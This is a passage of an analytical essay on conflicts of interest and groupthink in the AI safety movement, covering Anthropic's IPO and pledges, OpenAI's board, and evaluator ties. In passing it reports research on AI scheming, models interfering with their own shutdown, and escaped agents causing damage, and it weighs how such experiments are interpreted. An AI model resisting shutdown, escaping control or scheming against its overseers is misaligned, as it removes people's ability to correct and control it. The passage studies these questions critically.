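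Hinton and Bengio's agreement with the movement is not wholly independent, because by 2023 anyone who looked into AI risk would have met arguments that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had made popular. Eminent scientists also disagree with one another. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed the fear that AI will take over. Hinton and Bengio show that an expert can take the danger seriously without belonging to the movement, which many of its critics have doubted, but their concern doesn't show that the movement's higher estimates of the risk are right.

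### Disagreement among safety researchers

AI safety has a good deal of open disagreement, which groupthink should suppress. Within the follow-up's concerned group alone, final estimates ranged from 2.4 to 55 per cent. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports Euan McLean's interviews with 17 safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive and what could go wrong. Many expected human-level AI to resemble today's language models with improvements, but several thought it would need breakthroughs. The most common fear was a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but some rejected the assumptions behind it, and others worried more about misuse or a gradual collapse of human institutions.

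McLean also asked what mistakes the AI safety movement had made. The answers included too much reliance on theoretical argument, insularity, too little independent thought and excessive closeness to the leading AI companies. Outsiders make most of the same complaints. It is reassuring that insiders make them too, but people who disagree about how to pursue a goal can still share a mistaken belief about the goal itself. All 17 had chosen to work on AI safety, so hardly any of them were likely to think the whole subject misguided.

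Summerfield and colleagues (2025) make a more specific charge in *Lessons from a Chimp*. Most of them worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, so it would be hard to accuse them of indifference to AI risk. They compare research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its makers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers were fond of their animals, hoped for a great discovery, and gave great weight to striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee that signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Later analysis suggested that another chimpanzee's signing was largely imitation of his teachers.

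Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers who study scheming in AI are making similar mistakes. These researchers rely too much on anecdotes, often lack proper control conditions and a clear theory of what scheming is, and describe a model's output with words, such as "pretend", that assume human motives. In some well-known experiments, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs, then presented its ruthlessness as a finding. The paper adds that much of this work comes from a small, overlapping set of authors who already believe that dangerous AI is near. It recommends better controls and more careful language, but does not rule out scheming as a danger.

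Safety researchers have a reasonable answer to part of this, which is that safety often depends on what a system does, regardless of what is going on inside it. An ape that only imitates its teacher has not learned language, but an AI system that only imitates a saboteur can still delete a company's files. Artificial conditions can also be useful, as they are in crash tests, provided that nobody reports the results as the rate of failures in ordinary use. OpenAI's escaped agents did damage outside any experiment, though that alone does not show that they had secret goals.

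The answer is weaker where researchers infer motives. If a model resists being switched off because its instructions were confusing, clearer instructions may solve the problem, but resistance driven by a survival motive would need a very different remedy. In 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and the MATS mentor Neel Nanda, both of Google DeepMind, examined a widely reported experiment in which models had interfered with their own shutdown. When they told the models plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the interference disappeared. They had found the sort of over-interpretation that Summerfield and colleagues describe, and they published the result on the community's own forum.

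## Ties to AI companies

Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result also suited their employer, Google, whose Gemini was among the models they examined. There is no reason to doubt their honesty, but a sceptic could ask whether they would have looked as hard for an innocent explanation if only a rival's model had misbehaved. They had a conflict of interest whether or not it affected their conclusions, because their job was to find the truth and their salaries gave them a reason to prefer one answer. AI safety has many such conflicts, because members of one fairly small network have founded AI companies, invested in them, tested their models and campaigned against them.

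### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI was then a non-profit whose wealthy backers had pledged $1 billion, so it could probably have managed without the grant. Open Philanthropy expected to achieve more through the partnership than through the money. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and lived with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

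Readers could take these ties into account but could not tell whether a stranger with the same plans would have got the money. It is also hard to say what the partnership achieved. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Its release of ChatGPT in 2022 set off the kind of commercial race that many safety researchers had hoped to avoid. OpenAI might well have done all this without Open Philanthropy, but nobody has pointed to an important decision that it made more cautiously because Karnofsky was on the board.

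### Anthropic's founders and first investors

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with five colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, cites former employees who say the group thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some of these former employees also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from AI safety, and many came from effective altruism.

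Much of Anthropic's early money came from people connected to effective altruism. Jaan Tallinn led the first investment round, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX invested about $500 million the following year. Tallinn and Moskovitz, two of the largest donors to independent AI safety research, therefore owned part of a company that the researchers they funded might need to criticise. Moskovitz later moved a large stake into a non-profit vehicle, so any gains from those shares would go to causes he supports rather than to him.

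Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was starting a competitor, Anthropic. In 2023 he announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* that he would explore safety standards, under which AI companies would promise not to build or release systems that pose too much risk. The companies would enforce the standards themselves at first, and governments might take over later. He continued this work at a think tank, and wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he was drawn to it partly because it was well outside his usual network. In 2025 he joined Anthropic. He had been open about his marriage, but any standard strict enough to halt Anthropic would have cost his household a great deal of money.

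Whether Anthropic is an effective altruist company depends on whether one looks at identity, participation or money. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), Émile Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of the movement, calls the company "basically an EA organization" and Dario Amodei one of the very first effective altruists. According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Amodei now denies any link. His sister told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the term.

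KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes a car trip on which Amodei and Jared Kaplan, another founder, discussed effective altruism's central question of how to find the charitable causes that do the most good. They were doctoral students at the time. Amodei may sincerely have stopped identifying with the movement since then. He also has a commercial reason to keep his distance, because the Trump administration has made the movement a political target, as Forlini reports.

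### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Many people blamed effective altruism. In an essay on the affair, the journalist Lovely examined effective altruism's links to the board and the charge that the movement suffers from a "strange detachment from practical expertise".

Two of the four directors who voted to remove Altman had clear ties to the movement. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at a Georgetown University research centre that it funded. Tasha McCauley had served on the board of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The other two were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora. The board had six members, so Toner and McCauley could not have removed Altman without them. Sutskever later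 testified that he had written a 52-page memo against Altman for the other directors, and that much of the evidence came from OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati.

The law firm that OpenAI hired to review the dismissal concluded that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because they were concerned about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its research. Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information, including about OpenAI's safety procedures. These accounts are compatible, because a director can distrust what she is told about safety without thinking that any particular product is dangerous.

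The directors' ties to the movement matter more because of Anthropic. A month before the vote, Toner had published a paper that compared Anthropic's caution favourably with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, and Altman had complained to her about it. After dismissing Altman, the board asked Dario Amodei whether he would replace him and merge OpenAI with Anthropic. Amodei declined. He had run research at OpenAI and was an obvious candidate, but he was also a former director's brother-in-law and belonged to the same circle as two of the current directors. OpenAI employees had good reason to find this suspicious, even if the directors only wanted someone they thought would be careful.

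After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. Many employees were loyal to Altman, but they had also been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and his removal put the sale at risk. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they could not run the company without its staff. Anthropic's board might face the same problem, with far more money at stake, if it wanted to stop work on a dangerous model.

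### Testing the work of former colleagues

METR has staff from both the companies whose models it tests and the organisations that fund AI safety. Transformer reports that its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and that it has hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. METR began as a project of a research centre founded by Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher who had shared a house with Karnofsky. At the time of the article, Christiano was head of safety at the US government's centre for testing AI, and his wife was a senior adviser on AI at Coefficient.

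Few people outside the AI companies know how to test an advanced model, so an evaluation organisation that refused to hire their former employees would probably do worse work. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled these ties in good faith, but past employment and funding create different conflicts of interest. Evaluators who once worked for a company may go easy on old colleagues, or be unusually hard on an employer they left in anger. If they depend on a grantmaker, they may hesitate to report that the grantmaker's favourite approach does not work.

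METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. This rule addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but it does not settle whether an evaluator should accept a gift from a company's employee, who may own millions of dollars' worth of shares in the company.

### What Anthropic's shares could pay for

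Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November 2026. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares, so the pledge was worth about $112 billion at the offering price. A month earlier, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private share price. The founders did not increase their pledge between the two estimates.

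Canelakes (2026) explains in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders' pledge is only one of several sources of charitable money. The values below are for a price of $83.

| Source | Approximate value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112bn | Revocable; founders cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | Anthropic has contributed the shares but announced no timetable for giving |
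| Company's match of employees' pledges | $46bn | Depends on what employees pledge |
| Employees' pledged shares | $20bn | Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027 |

In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. No one could sue a founder for backing out, and the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom. Employees' donations look more certain. About half of the staff take part in the donation programme, and Anthropic matches the shares they pledge three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones.

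By the table's estimates, longer-serving employees account for about two thirds of employee pledges and, because they received a better match, almost four fifths of pledges and matching funds combined. People who joined when Anthropic recruited largely from AI safety and effective altruism may therefore influence a much larger share of the money than their share of today's 5,000 staff.

### When the money comes back

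Effective altruists persuaded people to work on AI safety, some of those people became rich at Anthropic, and their donations may soon fund the groups that assess the company. This can create a conflict of interest even if nobody planned it. For example, a think tank that wants the government to halt Anthropic's research would be asking some of its donors to fund advocacy that would wipe out their own fortunes if it succeeded.

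The pledge by Anthropic's founders is large enough to matter for AI safety even if most of the money stays invested or goes to other causes. The funders on Manifund's list expected to give AI safety about $1.85 billion in 2026. The founders could match that by giving 1.7 per cent of their pledge each year.

So far, few of the gifts fit this pattern. Anthropic has promised $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people at non-profits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area. One of the first San Francisco grants went to a food bank. Amodei has said he worries most about wealth becoming so concentrated that it breaks society. If the founders spend their money on that problem, the groups that assess Anthropic may receive little of it.

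The pledges create another conflict of interest, which a sincere effective altruist may find harder to resist than greed. If an honest warning from one of the founders cut the share price by 1 per cent, the founders' pledge would shrink by about $1.1 billion. At GiveWell's estimated cost per life saved with malaria nets, that money would have saved around 200,000 lives, though GiveWell could not spend that much on nets at that price. Someone with no interest in personal wealth might keep quiet to protect the donations. The same pressure could affect global health charities that hope for a share of the money, even though people would not think of them as part of the AI industry.

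### Which safeguards exist

In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic promises not to use the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. This rules out the most direct way of buying influence with that money, but Anthropic can still spend its other money on politics. It has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic also controls the fund, which is a company it wholly owns. It chose a company over a charity for flexibility, and has said it will publish more about how the fund will make decisions.

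Anthropic's founders can give away most of their wealth without losing control of the company. A special share gives them a combined 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. According to Sataua, each founder can give away 98 per cent of the ordinary shares they held at the time of the sale and still help decide how to cast those votes. This has some merit, because a founder who has given away nearly everything has less to lose by stopping a dangerous project. But the founders are also the people a safeguard would most need to restrain.

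A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint a majority of Anthropic's board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read writer on AI safety, doubts that the trust would be much of a check. He concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule it, and that its members look well suited to good corporate governance but not specifically to AI safety.

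Outside the company, the best protection is funding that does not depend on the company's success. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, so it can criticise a model without upsetting a donor. An evaluator could also refuse or cap gifts from anyone who owns shares in a company it assesses. Pooling the donations in a fund would protect it less. That might hide which employee gave what, but the evaluator's staff would still know they could lose their jobs if Anthropic's share price fell.

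### The split of 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. He objected mainly to the race to build AI systems that improve themselves. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Senior employees rarely agree in public with someone who has just resigned in protest.

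Anthropic also dropped a promise to halt development if it could not control its models' risks, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). Safety researchers who had defended the company had seen that promise as one of the best reasons to trust it.

Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI, gave a less flattering account of the resignation. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he argues that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined the industry, and that a network of effective altruists helped him publicise his departure. Both claims could be true without making his warning wrong. Coxon reportedly left two months before he would have received his shares, which suggests that he was sincere. Goertzel's theory is also hard to reconcile with the idea that effective altruists protect Anthropic, since it implies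 that they organised a worldwide campaign against the company two months before its shares went on sale.

On the day trading began, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful successors. Steven Adler of Guidelight told Nolan, without saying how many, that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anyone who expects the most advanced AI to be the most dangerous will worry most about whichever company seems likely to build it first, so the remark is less of an insult than it sounds.

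Anthropic says it wants a "race to the top", in which it shows that a careful company can succeed and competitors copy its precautions to keep up. Anthropic must stay near the front for this to work. If competitors don't copy a burdensome precaution, the same reasoning gives Anthropic an excuse to drop it. Mowshowitz finds both this pressure and this excuse in the filing, where Anthropic tells investors that it will fall behind unless AI takes over more of its own development, and treats most proposals for slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do together.

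Anthropic has since made one small concession on its own. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous abilities by two or three days.

### Handing decisions to AI

Another dispute concerns who should be in charge once AI is far more intelligent than people. In late November Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over decisions to such systems and, in many cases, should. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, both said people should stay in charge. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that letting it govern a society is different from letting it complete a task such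 as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is reasonable, but many cases fall in between. A government might let AI recommend how to divide a health budget, then stop checking because the recommendations are usually good. After a few years, its officials might no longer know how to divide the budget themselves, even though nobody voted to put AI in charge. Altman and Wang also run businesses that compete with Anthropic, and their products could lead to the same result.

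Some critics have in mind a more drastic handover, in which AI systems replace people altogether and the systems' happiness makes up for the loss. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has argued in the magazine *AI Frontiers* that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with happy machines. Effective altruists are more likely than most people to have considered this future, but only 27 per cent of them agreed in 2022 that most of the future's value lies in digital or other non-biological minds. Someone can also believe this and still want humanity to survive. No comparable survey of Anthropic's staff exists, so the number who would welcome either kind of handover is unknown.

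### Joining the company one fears

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), Connor Williams connects this dispute to money. He argues that effective altruists have become too close to AI companies and too willing to let AI take charge of the future, and that humanists should lead instead. He published the article on the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025, after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, to help write the document that describes how its AI model, Claude, should think and behave. Yet he believes that the technology Anthropic is building has at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thinks that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not allow any company to try.

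He joined anyway because he thinks the world is not that wise, and other companies will keep building AI with or without him. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. An AI company that cares about safety can test precautions on the latest models, share evidence of danger and support regulation. He thinks these benefits probably outweigh the harm Anthropic does by speeding up the race, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He also thinks a person can do good work at a harmful company, so his decision does not depend entirely on whether Anthropic is good for the world.

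Carlsmith concedes much to critics like Williams. He agrees that Anthropic already employs a worrying share of the people who care about safety, which could encourage groupthink and make them less willing to criticise the company, and he admits he is adding to the problem. He also recognises that his colleagues may change his mind for bad reasons. He negotiated the right to publish his opinions on AI without Anthropic's approval, except when writing about his own work there, but thinks informal pressure could still affect him.

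Shares are the hardest of these ties to handle. In the comments on his announcement, Carlsmith acknowledged that an employee with equity could lose a lot of money if Anthropic dropped out of the AI race. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security, his freedom to change jobs and perhaps a family. He has promised to reconsider, and to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave. This is unusually candid, but a promise to notice one's own bias is a weak safeguard, because the bias itself may keep a person from noticing it.

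Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should leave the AI race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would. Karnofsky, giving his personal opinion in an interview, said he would want no part of an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve, and whether it would inspire regulation or only make other companies laugh. That is a sensible question, but the people answering it would own shares in the company. Outsiders could more easily trust the answer if Anthropic had said in advance what evidence would make it stop.

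### Has membership softened the criticism?

Shared membership in effective altruism does not guarantee loyalty to AI companies. In 2026, Hubinger agreed with Coxon, and Mowshowitz told his readers that Anthropic was playing down the danger to investors. Hendrycks has attacked both the movement and the companies, although his organisation received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

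Many of the loudest critics had little to lose. Coxon had given up his job, and Adler had never worked for Anthropic. Even if a few people speak out, hundreds of others could be saying less than they think, and we can infer almost nothing about the rest of a staff of more than 5,000 from one resignation. Warning about AI in general is also easier than criticising a particular decision by one's employer. One reader of Carlsmith's announcement noticed that many Anthropic employees seemed to share his fears, but the company's lobbying did not reflect them.

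According to Nolan, Anthropic counted AI safety researchers among its closest allies for most of its five years, and their open break with the company came only in the months before the share sale. Friendship may have made them slow to object. But they may also have trusted Anthropic while it promised to stop if necessary, and turned against it when it withdrew the promise, as impartial observers would have done.

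Companies can discourage criticism even when effective altruism plays no part. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that the standard for claims about AI's benefits was much lower than for claims about its harms. Researchers learned not to start projects they might not be allowed to publish. Employees with no interest in effective altruism would have faced the same pressure, so outsiders cannot assume that a safety researcher who holds back criticism does so because of friendship or shared beliefs.

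A better test would compare how evaluators treat different companies. If evaluators with ties to Anthropic judged its models more leniently than government evaluators did, but the two groups agreed about OpenAI's models, that would be good evidence of favouritism. Researchers could also record what safety groups say about Anthropic now and compare it with what they say after spring 2027, when many of its employees will be free to give their shares away. They could then check whether groups that received donations became gentler towards the company while similar groups that did not stayed the same. This comparison would be convincing only if it began before anyone knew which groups would get the money.
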